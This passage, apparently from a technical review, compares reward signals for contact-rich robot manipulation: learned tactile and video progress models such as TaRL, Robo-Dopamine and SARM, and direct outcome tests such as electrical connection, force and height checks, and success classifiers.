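The evidence on new object positions is broader. ReWiND, trained on the same single-position recordings as TaRL, failed when the object was elsewhere. A second version, trained on several positions, separated successes from failures by about 0.5 in familiar positions but only 0.1 in new ones. When Wu, Chang and colleagues plotted the features that each network extracted, the visual features from familiar and new positions formed distinct groups, while the tactile features largely overlapped. This is expected, because moving a gear 10 cm across the table changes the picture but hardly changes how the gear presses against the fingers.

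ReWiND is a fair control for the effect of the sensor because it is otherwise so similar to TaRL, but it is a weaker test of whether a robotics team should buy tactile sensors. Zhang and colleagues designed it to learn from a small set of demonstrations, whereas Robometer had a vastly larger training set. A model with that much training might handle a displaced gear far better, though it still couldn't measure force. Comparing TaRL with Robometer would therefore show how much of TaRL's advantage comes from touch and how much from ReWiND's narrow training.

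Insensitivity to position is also a drawback, because tactile readings can't show whether the gripper is moving towards the right hole and may not even show what the fingers are touching. In *See to Touch*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-fingered hand with a reward that measured how closely its attempts resembled a human-guided demonstration. When they included touch in that reward, the hand learned poor solutions, such as pinching its fingers together to activate the sensors. They therefore kept touch as an input to the policy and based the reward on images alone. The incentive for such solutions was weaker in TaRL's simulations, because the task reward also covered reaching, lifting and transporting the object.

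Wu, Chang and colleagues got the best results using both kinds of score, with ReWiND and TaRL weighted at 0.175 each in peg insertion, gear assembly and nut threading. The policies learned faster, and success in peg insertion rose substantially. But adding a second score at the same weight also doubles the total weight of the shaping reward, so part of the improvement could have come from stronger shaping.

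### Could something simpler do the same job?

Wu, Chang and colleagues tested whether TaRL's score helps when reinforcement learning already has access to touch. They gave compressed tactile maps and the simulator's description of the state to both the policy and the critic, a network that many algorithms train to predict how much reward will follow from the current state. A critic with access to touch could in principle learn that a firm grasp leads to success, but adding TaRL's score still improved learning and final success in peg insertion, gear assembly and nut threading.

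A handcrafted alternative, tested in nut threading, used touch to detect when the robot was holding the nut and gave a reward whenever it was. Policies learned more slowly with this reward than with TaRL because, once the nut is in the gripper, the reward is the same whether the nut is turning smoothly on the thread or jammed at an angle.

The first experiment is good evidence that a touch reward can help even when the policy already receives touch input. The second is weaker evidence against handcrafted rewards in general, because the handcrafted reward it tested covered only the grasp, and the hard part of nut threading comes afterwards. A handcrafted reward that also responded to sideways force or sudden slip would have been a stronger baseline.

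### Discarded force and zero labels

Dividing by the largest displacement removes some of the information that makes touch useful. Suppose the largest displacement of a sensor's surface is 0.1 mm at first contact, 0.2 mm halfway in and 0.4 mm at the end. Dividing by 0.4 mm gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the robot squeezes and pushes twice as hard throughout, the displacements might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 mm, and dividing by 0.8 mm gives the same three values. TaRL receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same score.

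The loss is only partial, because the division preserves the ratio of sideways to inward displacement. If the robot grips equally hard in two attempts but pushes harder in one, that ratio is higher in the harder push. A seal that needs 20 N to close could therefore still leave a usable trace, provided the grip is consistent. TaRL can't detect an attempt that is too forceful or too gentle overall.

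That matters a great deal in some tasks. *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (2026) notes that a policy can complete a lift while exceeding its force limit. *OmniTacTune* uses absolute thresholds instead, with a reward bonus when the average depth of the dent in the sensor passes one threshold and a safety penalty when marker movement passes another. These thresholds keep force within bounds, but someone has to set them for the sensor and the object. TaRL's normalisation doesn't need such thresholds, but it doesn't keep force within bounds either. It probably helps with transfer between objects. With no further training, a model trained on placing a box also distinguished good attempts from bad ones at placing a can, and sped up learning on the new task.

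The zero labels cause a different difficulty. In a failed nut-threading attempt, the robot may grasp the nut well, carry it to the bolt and then cross-thread it. TaRL's training target is 0 for every step, including the good grasp. Suppose that halfway through, the same tactile history occurs in all 200 successful recordings and in 300 of the failed ones. The target is 0.5 in the successes and 0 in the failures. If every recording counts equally, and leaving the reversed ones aside, the score with the smallest squared error is

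(200 × 0.5 + 300 × 0) / 500 = 0.2

The good grasp therefore scores 0.2, even though the attempt is halfway done. This score is progress multiplied by the chance of success, here 0.5 × 0.4, and that chance depends on which failures are in the training data.

Failed attempts that end with a nearly seated part have a target of zero, which helps protect against false credit. If touch distinguishes these attempts from successes at all, training strongly pushes the model to score them low. The target is less helpful as guidance early in a task, because good partial work receives little credit. Robometer avoids choosing between protection and guidance by comparing attempts, and nothing about touch rules out the same approach.

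Each task also needs its own TaRL model and tactile demonstrations, which Wu, Chang and colleagues name as the main limitation. They leave open whether one model, trained on vision and touch across many tasks, could handle new tasks without retraining. Large video-based models already offer some of that flexibility. A laboratory that must collect a thousand tactile recordings for every new connector may reasonably prefer to write a success test by hand.

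### Earlier rewards that used force

Wu, Chang and colleagues describe TaRL as the first method to learn rewards from tactile demonstrations. Their paper doesn't cite DREM, which Wu, Lian and colleagues presented six years earlier in *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020). DREM learned a progress reward from a fixed camera, a wrist camera and a wrist force/torque sensor, and Wu, Lian and colleagues called it the first attempt to learn dense rewards from several kinds of sensor.

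DREM converts the images and the last eight force readings into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures progress by distance to the goal:

progress = 1 − (distance from now to goal) / (distance from start to goal)

Training arranges the embeddings so that later states lie closer to the goal. Progress is the fraction by which the distance to the goal has shrunk since the start. If the starting state lies 0.8 from the goal and the current state 0.2, progress is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The training data can be generated from a single demonstration. A simulated robot starts with the peg already in the hole and tries 500 random movements. The software keeps the state that best matches the corresponding point in the demonstration, then repeats from there until the peg is back in free space. Each state's time label comes from its number of steps back from the goal.

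Wu, Lian and colleagues tested the reward on four scripted attempts at inserting a peg. In a direct insertion, the score rose steadily from 0 to 1. When the peg landed slightly off-centre and the robot had to search for the hole, the score rose until contact, stayed roughly flat during alignment, and rose again as the peg went in. In a failed search, the score also rose and levelled off, then fell below 0.1 when the peg lost contact and the vertical force dropped to about zero. Random movements scored near 0 throughout.

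DREM had force readings and still showed a flat stretch while the robot aligned the peg, the difficult part of the task. This complicates the argument from gear assembly, because it shows that a reward model that measures force can also plateau during contact. The sudden drop looks like a response to contact, but it seems to exaggerate the loss of progress, because a peg that has just lost contact is probably still close to the hole.

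In experiments run entirely in simulation, policies trained with the full DREM reward learned faster and succeeded more often than policies trained with an image-only version. But the full-reward policies also received force readings as input, while all the others had only images, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the input. The image-only reward still beat a handcrafted distance reward and a plain success signal in both tasks, peg insertion with 2.4 mm of clearance and USB insertion with 1.0 mm, so cameras were evidently enough for a useful reward at those clearances.

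In a follow-up, *Learning Dense Reward with Temporal Variant Self-Supervision*, Wu, Luo and Li (2022) found that working backwards from the goal suits images better than forces. When they replayed backward-sampled actions in the forward direction, the force readings did not necessarily match. They therefore generated data by sampling forwards from points along a demonstration instead. Their model used force readings to help learn how images change from one step to the next, but the progress formula compares image embeddings, so force affects the reward only indirectly. They tested it in simulation on a lap joint and a door. For the door, policies learned faster than with a handcrafted distance reward or a success signal.

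The mismatch in forces also raises a doubt about TaRL's reversed recordings. Friction resists the plug's motion, so it drags the sensor's surface one way when the robot pushes the plug into a port and the other way when it pulls the plug out. A reversed video of an insertion looks much like a real withdrawal, but a reversed tactile recording still shows the sideways drag of an insertion. TaRL therefore learns about lost progress partly from contact that no robot would produce. Its 800 failed attempts per task may make up for this, and a comparison with and without the reversed recordings would show whether the problem matters.

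TaRL's claim to be first holds if "tactile" means fingertip sensors used without images. Wu, Luo and Li named a reward based purely on tactile sensors as future work, which supports that reading. But progress rewards had included contact before 2026, and other work has also used fingertip contact in rewards. *Tac2Motion* (2025) included simulated touch in both the policy's input and the reward for removing lids with a robot hand. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses touch to reward planned actions for being consistent with an expert's, and cites HapticVLA, whose tactile rewards promote safe contact.

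### Separate scores for vision and touch

Touch can also guide a robot after its policy has finished training. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) built ViTaL, which leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts its actions just before the robot carries them out. They score vision and touch separately, arguing that the two become informative over different lengths of time. A video may take many steps to show which cup the robot is heading for, while a change in grip force is brief and local.

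The policy proposes ten plans. A network called a world model predicts the images and touch readings that each plan would produce. Robometer scores the predicted images over 16 steps, and ViTaL selects the best plan. ViTaL then adjusts the first eight steps to improve the predicted contact while staying close to the selected plan.

The touch score compares the predicted tactile reading with a short text such as "grasp lightly". One pretrained network converts the tactile image into a list of numbers, another converts the text into a comparable list, and the score is the similarity between the two. A vision-language model prepares the texts in advance by splitting the task into phases, each with a visual goal and a contact goal. This approach partly avoids TaRL's need for a separate reward model per task, but the world model still needs recordings of each task.

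Wu, Si and colleagues tested ViTaL on a real robot that wiped marks off a surface, inserted a peg and transferred liquid with a pipette, with 20 trials per method and task. They report that ViTaL improved overall success by 51% over the unsteered policy and by at least 33% over steering with vision or touch alone. With vision alone, the robot often chose the right target but made errors in contact, such as spilling the liquid. With touch alone, it gripped better but could miss the target.

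Wu, Si and colleagues also compared ViTaL with a simpler method that scaled the two scores and added them for each candidate action. ViTaL did at least 20% better. They report that the visual score often dominated the sum, which favoured actions that looked right but made poor contact. TaRL's combined reward is also a weighted sum, and it helped there, but TaRL uses it to train a policy over thousands of attempts rather than to choose one action out of ten.

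ViTaL's evaluation includes a large pretrained visual model, which the TaRL comparison lacks. For each task, Wu, Si and colleagues took 40 pairs of recordings in which people preferred one attempt to the other, and checked how often each score agreed with the human choice. Random guessing would agree half the time.

| Task | Robometer's video score | ViTaL's touch score |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 80% | 85% |
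| Peg insertion | 70% | 70% |
| Pipette transfer | 100% | 80% |

In peg insertion, where the case for touch should be strongest, the two scores agreed with people equally often. When they used the world model's predictions instead of real recordings, the touch score was slightly ahead, at 77.5% against 72.5%, but the standard errors were about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Both scores are still useful, because they may fail on different pairs, and steering with both worked better than with either alone.

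The touch score may also have been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its sensor. Wu, Si and colleagues note that tactile networks have been trained on far less data than vision-language models, and that errors in the world model's predictions accumulate, especially for subtle contact events.

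## The case for better cameras and better training data

Wrist cameras, larger images and continuous video can show much of what a distant camera and a few small frames miss. Some researchers therefore want to improve cameras and training data before adding another kind of sensor.

Cameras have the advantage in both cost and available data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FD-VLA*, describe force/torque sensors as expensive or fragile and note that many robots lack them. Video is also plentiful. Tan and colleagues trained Robo-Dopamine's reward model on about 3,400 hours of it, from real robots, simulators and cameras worn by people doing tasks by hand. TaRL, by comparison, needed 1,000 tactile recordings for each simulated task. Training on so much video takes a lot of computing power, though. The larger version of Robo-Dopamine's model took about 14 days on 128 high-end graphics processors.

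### How Robo-Dopamine judges progress

Tan and colleagues attribute missed fine progress to the use of single views. When a hand covers a block during stacking, for example, a single-view model can no longer track the block and its scores become noisy. Their own model receives synchronised images from a front camera and both wrists. They prompt it to take the overall layout from the front view, check the wrist views for slipping, wedging and misalignment, and give a wrist view priority over the front view if it shows a bad grasp. During training, they randomly hide some views so that the model learns to work without them.

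People mark the key moments in a demonstration, and software places the same number of sample points between each moment and the next. Point i out of M gets progress i/M. The software then computes the signed hop between pairs of points, which is positive for an advance and negative for a setback. Random pairs would mostly show small advances, so the software groups pairs by hop size and the time between images, then draws evenly from each group. As a result, large setbacks appear as often as small advances, and elapsed time is a poor guide to the hop.

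The final score averages the chained estimate with the estimates from the start and goal images. Suppose progress was 0.6 at the previous step and the model predicts a hop of 0.5. The chained estimate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A hop of 0.74 from the start image to the current one gives an estimate of 0.74, and a hop of −0.14 from the goal image back to the current one gives 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. The average of the three is 0.80. In an ablation on three real tasks, policies trained with this average succeeded in 85.0% of trials, compared with 62.5% to 70.0% for policies trained with only one of the estimates.

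An optional check compares the estimates from the start and the goal, which tend to disagree when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. The software computes a weight

w = exp(−α × D²)

where D is the difference between the two estimates divided by their mean. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.7, D is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At α = 20, the value listed for the simulation experiments, w is about 0.29, so the score moves only 29% as far as it would if the two agreed.

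Neither the average nor the check protects against an unlatched plug that looks latched. The current image looks the same as the goal image, so the estimate from the goal is 1. The estimate from the start will be about as high, so the check detects no error. The training data may also encourage the mistake. About 5% of the examples are pairs of images taken very close together in time, which are labelled as no progress to keep the model from detecting false changes in a still scene. If a latch closes between two such images, the model learns to count latching as no progress.

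### From scores to rewards

A policy that earns the plain change in progress can learn to stall. With a discount factor γ below 1, those rewards add up to

−(initial progress) + (1 − γ) × (p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the progress scores at successive steps. The policy therefore gains from every step it spends at a high score, and holding a part safely near the goal can pay better than risking the last movement. Tan and colleagues use this reward instead:

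reward = success + γ × new progress − old progress

The progress terms now add up to minus the initial progress, whatever the policy does, so they can't change which policy is best. They also penalize waiting. At γ = 0.98, staying at a score of 0.95 gives 0.98 × 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.019 per step. Without this correction, success in the ablation fell from 85.0% to 41.3%.

However, the success term also comes from the cameras. It is 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so that the robot can train without constant human monitoring. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the goal of reaching an estimated progress of 0.95, which the robot might do without latching the plug.

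### Robo-Dopamine's results

Tan and colleagues use "progress accuracy" to measure how well the model sorts finished attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. They collected 60 attempts each at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk, with equal numbers of each outcome. The model sorted 167 of the 180 correctly (92.8%), compared with 83.9% when it had only one view. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, also reached 83.9%, and the general-purpose models often mistook near misses for successes. This is good evidence for specialised training data, but none of the three tasks involves a tight fit. An attempt also counted as a success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6, and an unlatched plug could easily meet both thresholds.

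The value-order correlation averaged 0.953 over seven datasets. The model compares images without being given their frame numbers, so it can't have reached this score by counting frames. But a model can order the frames of successful recordings without being able to detect a failed insertion.

The policy experiments are more relevant to contact and fine precision. Three of the eight real tasks demand precision: fitting a block with four holes onto four pegs with millimetre tolerance, putting a battery into a circuit and flipping a switch, and capping a pen. The table gives successes out of 20 trials, and its last three columns show the trained policy under changed conditions.

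| Task | Imitation only | Robo-Dopamine | Changed object | Changed layout | Changed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block onto pegs | 7 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Circuit | 5 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Pen cap | 8 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 16 |

In one trial, a person moved the peg board while the robot was approaching it. The robot missed, the progress score dropped sharply, and the robot then realigned the block and inserted it.

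Average success across the eight tasks reached 95.2%. According to the abstract, policies rose from near zero to 95% success in about 150 rollouts (attempts on the robot), or roughly an hour, after a single demonstration. In the results table, however, 150 is the number of rollouts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, which would be about 76%. The single demonstration was only for the reward model, while the policy started from 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person also corrected unsafe actions during training.

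The imitation baseline is also uncertain. Its reported average over the eight tasks is 9.8%, but the three tasks above would bring that average to 12.5% even if the other five scored zero. Reinforcement learning with only a success signal is a fairer baseline, and it reached 68.0%. Robo-Dopamine's reward added about 27 percentage points to that on the real robot. In simulation it added about one point, although policies trained with it needed fewer rollouts.

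These are strong results for cameras at millimetre precision. In the wrist view from the earlier example, a millimetre covers about six pixels. The outcomes are also easy to see, since a bulb lights when the circuit is complete. Tan and colleagues plan to add touch to sense force during insertion, and sound to detect events such as the click of a latch. They also want the model to process continuous video, because a pair of still images may not show whether a hand is grasping an object or releasing it.

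### Combining cameras well

Adding cameras can make progress scores less accurate if the software combines them badly. *AnyviewMeter* reports a test of Robometer on a simulated cube-picking task. The correlation between scores and progress was 0.788 for the best single camera, but averaging that camera's scores with those of the worst one lowered it to 0.434. Averaging the scores from all five cameras gave 0.501.

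Camera position matters because an image flattens depth. A cube on top of another cube can look much like a cube behind it, and a gripper moving straight away from the camera hardly moves in the image. *AnyviewMeter* adapts Robometer by adding a description of the line of sight through each image patch. For a camera at position c looking in direction d, the model receives d and the moment m = c × d. These six numbers fix the line in space. For lines from cameras A and B, the quantity

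d_A · m_B + m_A · d_B

is zero if the lines meet or run parallel. Any other value means that the two patches can't show the same point. The network starts with this calculation built in but may depart from it during training. It also processes simultaneous images from both cameras together, so that detail in one view can affect how it reads the other.

In simulated peg insertion, the average progress error was between 0.028 and 0.031, depending on camera angle and field of view. Averaging separate scores from a Robometer model fine-tuned on ordinary images gave errors between 0.049 and 0.076. The labels came from the simulator's record of the task, so they measured real progress rather than elapsed time. A low average can still hide a large error at the end. If the final half-millimetre takes up 1% of the frames, a model could be off by 0.3 on each of those frames and add only 0.003 to its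 average error.

In a separate test on cube picking, most of the improvement came from processing the views together, and camera geometry added a smaller gain. *AnyviewMeter* acknowledges that geometry can't recover what an obstruction hides, though another camera may capture it. On recordings of real robots doing three tasks with cups, average error fell from 0.103 to 0.081, but the recordings contained no failures, their labels followed elapsed time, and no policy learned from the scores.

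### Labels that follow the stages of a task

Better camera views can't correct training labels that misrepresent progress. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that labels based on elapsed time can be badly wrong for T-shirt folding. Some people flatten the shirt quickly and others slowly, so the same flat shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

SARM's labels depend on stages instead. People mark where each stage begins and ends, and software calculates the average share of the total time that each stage takes across all demonstrations. The label for a frame is then

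progress = share of completed stages + share of current stage × fraction of that stage elapsed

If flattening takes 40% of the time on average, a flat shirt always gets a progress score of 0.4, however long the person took to flatten it. One network predicts the stage and another predicts progress within it, using images and the robot's joint positions.

Chen and colleagues checked whether SARM and ReWiND recognised success, partial success or failure in 36 real attempts by policies. SARM was right in 35 cases and ReWiND in 27. When SARM was trained without rewound videos, it was right in only 30, although its error on successful demonstrations fell slightly, from 0.009 to 0.008. Accuracy on successful demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on failures.

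They also used the scores to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations. A policy trained this way folded shirts in 83% of trials when the shirts started flat, compared with 8% for ordinary imitation. When the shirts started crumpled, the rates were 67% and 0%.

SARM's labels would barely distinguish a latched plug from an unlatched one. Suppose an insertion takes ten seconds on average, with six for the approach, three for alignment, 0.8 for pushing and 0.2 for latching. SARM weights stages by their average duration, so latching gets 2% of the scale, and a plug that is fully pushed in but unlatched would correctly be labeled 0.98. Robo-Dopamine gives each stage an equal share, so it would label the same plug 0.75, provided that the annotators can tell when the latch engages, which they might not be able to do from the top camera that SARM's annotators watched.

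Marking stages by hand for every task also takes time. *SARM2* (2026) replaces these task-specific stages with 22 action primitives, basic movements that many tasks share.

### Training on failures

ReWiND makes artificial setbacks by playing successful videos backwards, but real failures involve events that no successful video contains. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) produce such events in simulation. They switch off collision avoidance so that the arm hits something, shift the target of a grasp so that the fingers close on air, or rotate the hand during transport so that the object falls. They also add noise to make movements jerky, and let some robots recover after a collision. The progress label rises until the failure and then falls. Software checks that each intended failure happened, because a shifted grasp sometimes picks up the object anyway.

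The dataset contains about 27,000 recordings, roughly 12,500 of them from this process. The model sees the current image and two earlier ones, then predicts progress and the type of outcome. Training it without any failures raised its average error from 0.081 to 0.131. Giving it only the current image raised the error from 0.081 to 0.096.

DenseReward had lower errors than the other reward models tested, but the test labels followed its own definition of progress. Even so, its average error on real recordings from DROID, a large robot dataset, was 0.259, about a quarter of the scale. When Fang and colleagues used its scores to train policies on a real robot, successes in ten trials rose from six to eight for stacking cups and from four to seven for putting a ball in a basket.

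None of the simulated failures is a near miss in an insertion. Each task consists of reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and the final check measures only the object's distance from its target. A simulator could stop plugs half a millimetre short and label them correctly, because it computes their exact depth. But it would also have to reproduce the latch and the lighting well enough for training on these examples to transfer to real plugs.

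ROBOREWARD, the reward model of Lee and colleagues, uses a method that takes less work. According to Fang and colleagues, it cuts successful videos short to create unfinished attempts. Cutting an insertion just before the latch snaps in gives an almost perfect near miss, with the right plug at the right depth but the gripper still holding and pushing it. Someone has to know when the latch snapped, and the model can learn only about differences that the images show.

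Lee and colleagues also compared 22 models on real-robot recordings with human-checked labels. Their fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Relevant training data evidently matters more than model size for judging robots.

### Predicting touch from images

Some researchers use tactile sensors during training and cameras afterwards. Fan and Guo's touch predictor uses the current wrist image, the two before it, and 14 numbers describing the robot's state at each of those moments. It outputs a contact map for both fingers and stays fixed while the policy learns. With these predictions, a policy's success was close to that with measured touch. One version predicts how much the tactile image differs from a reference image, which Fan and Guo say is not a calibrated measure of depth or force. A reward could use such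 a map to detect contact, but not to check whether a seal had been pressed with 20 N of force.

Zhao and colleagues do something similar with force. Their system predicts a compact force signal from images and the robot's state, then feeds it to a policy built on a vision-language model. In their physical experiments, the predicted signal worked better than readings from a force sensor. They suggest that combining force, vision and robot state before they reach the main model makes the information easier to use. This surprising result doesn't mean that the prediction contains more information about force than the sensor readings do.

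A predictor that receives both the commanded and actual positions of a robot's hand could estimate contact force without a force sensor, because many robots hold their position like a spring. If the stiffness is 2 N/mm and the hand stops 5 mm short of its commanded position, the robot is pushing with about 10 N. Images add clues such as a bending cable or a dent in a soft object.

A touch predictor, like a progress estimator, can't distinguish between cases with identical inputs. Suppose two plugs produce the same images and robot states, but one is pushed with 10 N of force and the other with 20 N. If both cases are equally common in the training data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 15 N for both, whereas a force sensor could distinguish them immediately.

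### Video rewards for a policy that uses touch

*See to Touch* is the best counterexample to the idea that contact-rich tasks need a tactile reward. Guzey and colleagues gave the policy touch readings from 15 sensors on a four-fingered hand, but computed its reward only from the images of a single camera. The reward compares the last ten frames of an attempt with the final frame of one successful demonstration. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the closer the lists are, the higher the reward. Each policy trained for at most 30 minutes on the robot.

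They tested six tasks, with ten trials each. The table gives the number of successes.

| Task | Touch in policy, video reward | Touch in policy, video and touch reward | No touch in policy, video reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a cup | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Standing a sponge on its side | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Turning over an eraser | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Unstacking bowls | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Picking up pliers | 7 | 4 | 6 |
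| Opening a mint box | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Average success | 73% | 35% | 31% |

With the same video reward, adding touch to the policy more than doubled the success rate, but adding touch to the reward as well cut that rate in half. Guzey and colleagues attribute the drop to noise that the tactile readings introduced into the reward. They combined vision and touch by joining the two lists of numbers, so a more careful combination might do better.

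The result depends on the kind of task. A camera can easily show whether a sponge is standing or a mint box is open, and the peg task used a cup rather than a tight hole. In such tasks, the hand may need touch to control its movements even when video is enough to judge the outcome.

Video rewards can also be sensitive to camera position. After the camera moved 2 cm and the policy was retrained with the old demonstration, success in unstacking bowls fell from 9 to 6 out of 10. It fell to 2 after a shift of up to 10 cm, and to 1 after a shift of 12 cm with a change of angle. Guzey and colleagues suggest using visual features that depend less on the camera's position, or including touch in the reward.

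## The case for measuring the outcome directly

A computer can detect whether a USB plug is connected without any camera or tactile sensor on the robot. Many manufactured parts allow a similar physical test. A mated connector carries a signal, a seated bearing sits at a known depth, and a tight nut resists turning. On the third view, a robot should use such a test wherever one exists, instead of relying on a model to infer success from pictures.

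### A live connection as the reward

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, trained a real robot arm to plug in connectors with three different rewards:

- The image reward compared a greyscale picture of 32 × 32 pixels with a picture of the finished insertion, pixel by pixel. The smaller the difference, the higher the reward.
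- The electrical reward was 1 if the connection was live and transmitting, and 0 otherwise.
- The distance reward depended on how far the gripper was from the known target position. It also penalised pressing down before the plug was in and rewarded it afterwards.

The connectors were a USB plug, a D-Sub plug with several pins to line up, and the Model-E, a waterproof industrial plug that needs considerable force. The robot learned by reinforcement learning alone, by reinforcement learning with demonstrations, or by adding learned corrections to a simple hand-written controller that moves straight towards the target. The table gives success rates over 25 trials. In the last column, the target was up to 1 mm from where the controller expected it.

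| Connector | Reward | Learning alone | With demonstrations | With controller | With controller, shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | Electrical | 16% | 100% | 88% | 84% |
| USB | Image | 36% | 88% | 100% | 80% |
| USB | Distance | 28% | – | 100% | 84% |
| D-Sub | Image | 0% | 52% | 100% | 64% |
| D-Sub | Distance | 16% | – | 100% | 60% |
| Model-E | Image | 0% | 20% | 100% | 76% |
| Model-E | Distance | 0% | – | 100% | 76% |

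The figures for the electrical and image rewards, both for learning alone and with the controller, come from an algorithm called soft actor-critic. A second algorithm, TD3, did better with the electrical reward when learning alone (44% against 16%), but it never inserted the USB plug with the image reward and the controller. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of reward. Schoettler and colleagues write that all methods reached very high success rates with the electrical reward, but the 16% and 44% contradict this.

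The controller makes the other results look better than they are. Without any learning, it inserted the USB and D-Sub plugs every time when the target was exactly where it expected, so the 100% success rates for those two plugs are weak evidence about the rewards. The shifted target is a better test because the controller alone succeeded in only 60% of trials for USB, 44% for D-Sub and 24% for Model-E. In that test, the results for the three USB rewards differ by a single trial out of 25. The policies trained with the image reward also received only images, while those trained with the electrical reward received the gripper's position and the vertical force. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an electrical reward trains a better policy than an image reward.

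It does show how an image reward can go wrong. Some policies trained without the controller learned to exploit false credit by moving the plug down in front of the socket or behind it, where the image resembled the goal. The controller prevented this by keeping the plug lined up with the socket, but only because it already knew where the socket was. A reward for a live connection could not be exploited this way, because the plug must be in the socket to make one.

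An electrical test isn't always enough. An Ethernet plug may carry data before its latch engages, then fall out when somebody moves the cable. If the task requires a latched plug, the robot also has to tug on it.

### Depth, torque and force

A robot arm has a sensor in each joint, and the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments give the gripper's position. If the gripper holds a part firmly, the gripper's height shows how deep the part has gone.

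*Leveraging Multi-modal Sensing for Robotic Insertion Tasks in R&D Laboratories* (Butterworth, Pizzuto and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses force and gripper height to check whether a glass vial has entered a slot in a rack. The robot lowers the vial until the measured force differs by more than 20% from its value at rest, then checks the gripper's height. Suppose the top of the rack is 60 mm above the table and the fingers hold the vial 40 mm above its base. If the gripper stops at 100 mm, the vial is standing on top of the rack, and the robot tries again at points spaced 2.5 mm apart. If it stops well below 100 mm, the vial is in a slot and the robot lets go.

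With force and height measurements, the robot placed 89.55% of the vials, compared with 48.78% with the camera alone. Its first attempts succeeded only 40.30% of the time, less often than the camera-only robot's, because the camera-only method took a second, closer picture before lowering the vial. The improvement came from retries, which the camera-only robot couldn't make because its software couldn't reliably detect the transparent vial and so couldn't recognize a failed placement before letting go.

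A third version used tactile sensors to decide when to stop, then applied the same height test. It placed 69.81% of the vials. Butterworth and colleagues suspect that the sensors' smooth surface let the vials slide and twist between the fingers. Sliding can also make the height test give a wrong result. If a vial standing on the rack slides 10 mm up between the fingers, the gripper stops at 90 mm and the test counts the vial as inserted. Much less sliding would cause such an error with a latch that closes over the last half-millimetre than with a vial that drops several centimetres.

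Torque alone can't distinguish a cross-threaded nut from a properly tightened one, but counting turns would help. A nut that should need six turns but reaches the torque limit after one is probably cross-threaded.

How a force changes over time can be more informative than its final value. Watson and colleagues recorded the forces at the wrist while their robot tilted a bearing into its hole. In a successful attempt, the bearing dropped in and pulled on the wrist, and the twisting force rose until the bearing's edge cleared the rim, then fell. In a failed attempt, the bearing hit the plate beside the hole and pushed back against the wrist, and the twisting force kept rising. People had already labelled these sample recordings as successes or failures, and the robot did not use the difference to judge its own work. The paper also cites an earlier classifier that learned to recognise failures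 from a single force axis and only 65 examples, though it worked for one task and only after the action had ended.

A force test can also give a false positive, as happened in an experiment with a pulley. The robot moved the pulley in a spiral over the end of a shaft and stopped when the forces or torques exceeded set limits, which was taken to mean that the pulley had dropped into place. When the pulley had tilted between the robot's fingers, the shaft pressed against the edges of the pulley's hole, and the forces or torques exceeded the same limits. The robot then let go, and the pulley fell off.

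### A camera that judges only the end

A success test can also use images. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robots directly on assembly tasks. Each task has its own trained classifier, which takes images from wrist or side cameras, cropped to the relevant area and reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and labels the task complete or incomplete. The robot receives a reward only if the label is "complete".

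An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect around 200 images of success and 1,000 of everything else. If the classifier then accepts unfinished attempts or rejects finished ones, the operator adds examples of those cases. The final classifier usually labels more than 95% of its test images correctly.

After one to two and a half hours of training per task, policies succeeded in 100% of trials at inserting a memory module, fitting a solid-state drive, plugging in a USB cable and pressing the cable into a tight clip. Policies that only imitated a comparable amount of human data succeeded in 29%, 79%, 26% and 95% of trials, respectively. Success on the USB task required a fully inserted plug and an open gripper. Judging the end state visually can therefore be enough for precise assembly, without estimating progress along the way.

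The robots also had guidance from 20 to 30 demonstrations per policy and from a person who took over when the policy got stuck, often at first and less as it improved. In the memory-module task, the classifier never had to make the hardest visual distinction, between a locked module and an unlocked one. Luo and colleagues counted a module as inserted if it was fully in the slot with its lock still open, because that made it easier to take out again. The strongest check on the whole assembly was a direct test of whether the computer would start up afterwards, and it did.

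Even rare errors matter if a classifier checks every image. At ten images per second, a ten-second attempt produces 100 images. If each image of an unfinished task had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If two images in a row had to pass, the chance would fall to about 1%.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later system that builds on HIL-SERL, uses a rule of this kind. The classifier grants a reward only if its confidence exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive images. This removes brief errors caused by a reflection or a passing shadow, but it does little about an unlatched plug that looks latched in every image.

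EvoHIL also keeps training its classifier while the robot works, because a fixed classifier can fail when the lighting or the scene changes. Only images that a person has confirmed as successes count as positive examples. All others count as provisional failures, even if the classifier labeled them as successes, so training doesn't reinforce its false positives. However, this mislabels successes that nobody confirmed, which makes the classifier stricter than it should be. EvoHIL puts a new version into use only if it passes an accuracy check, and then blends it in gradually.

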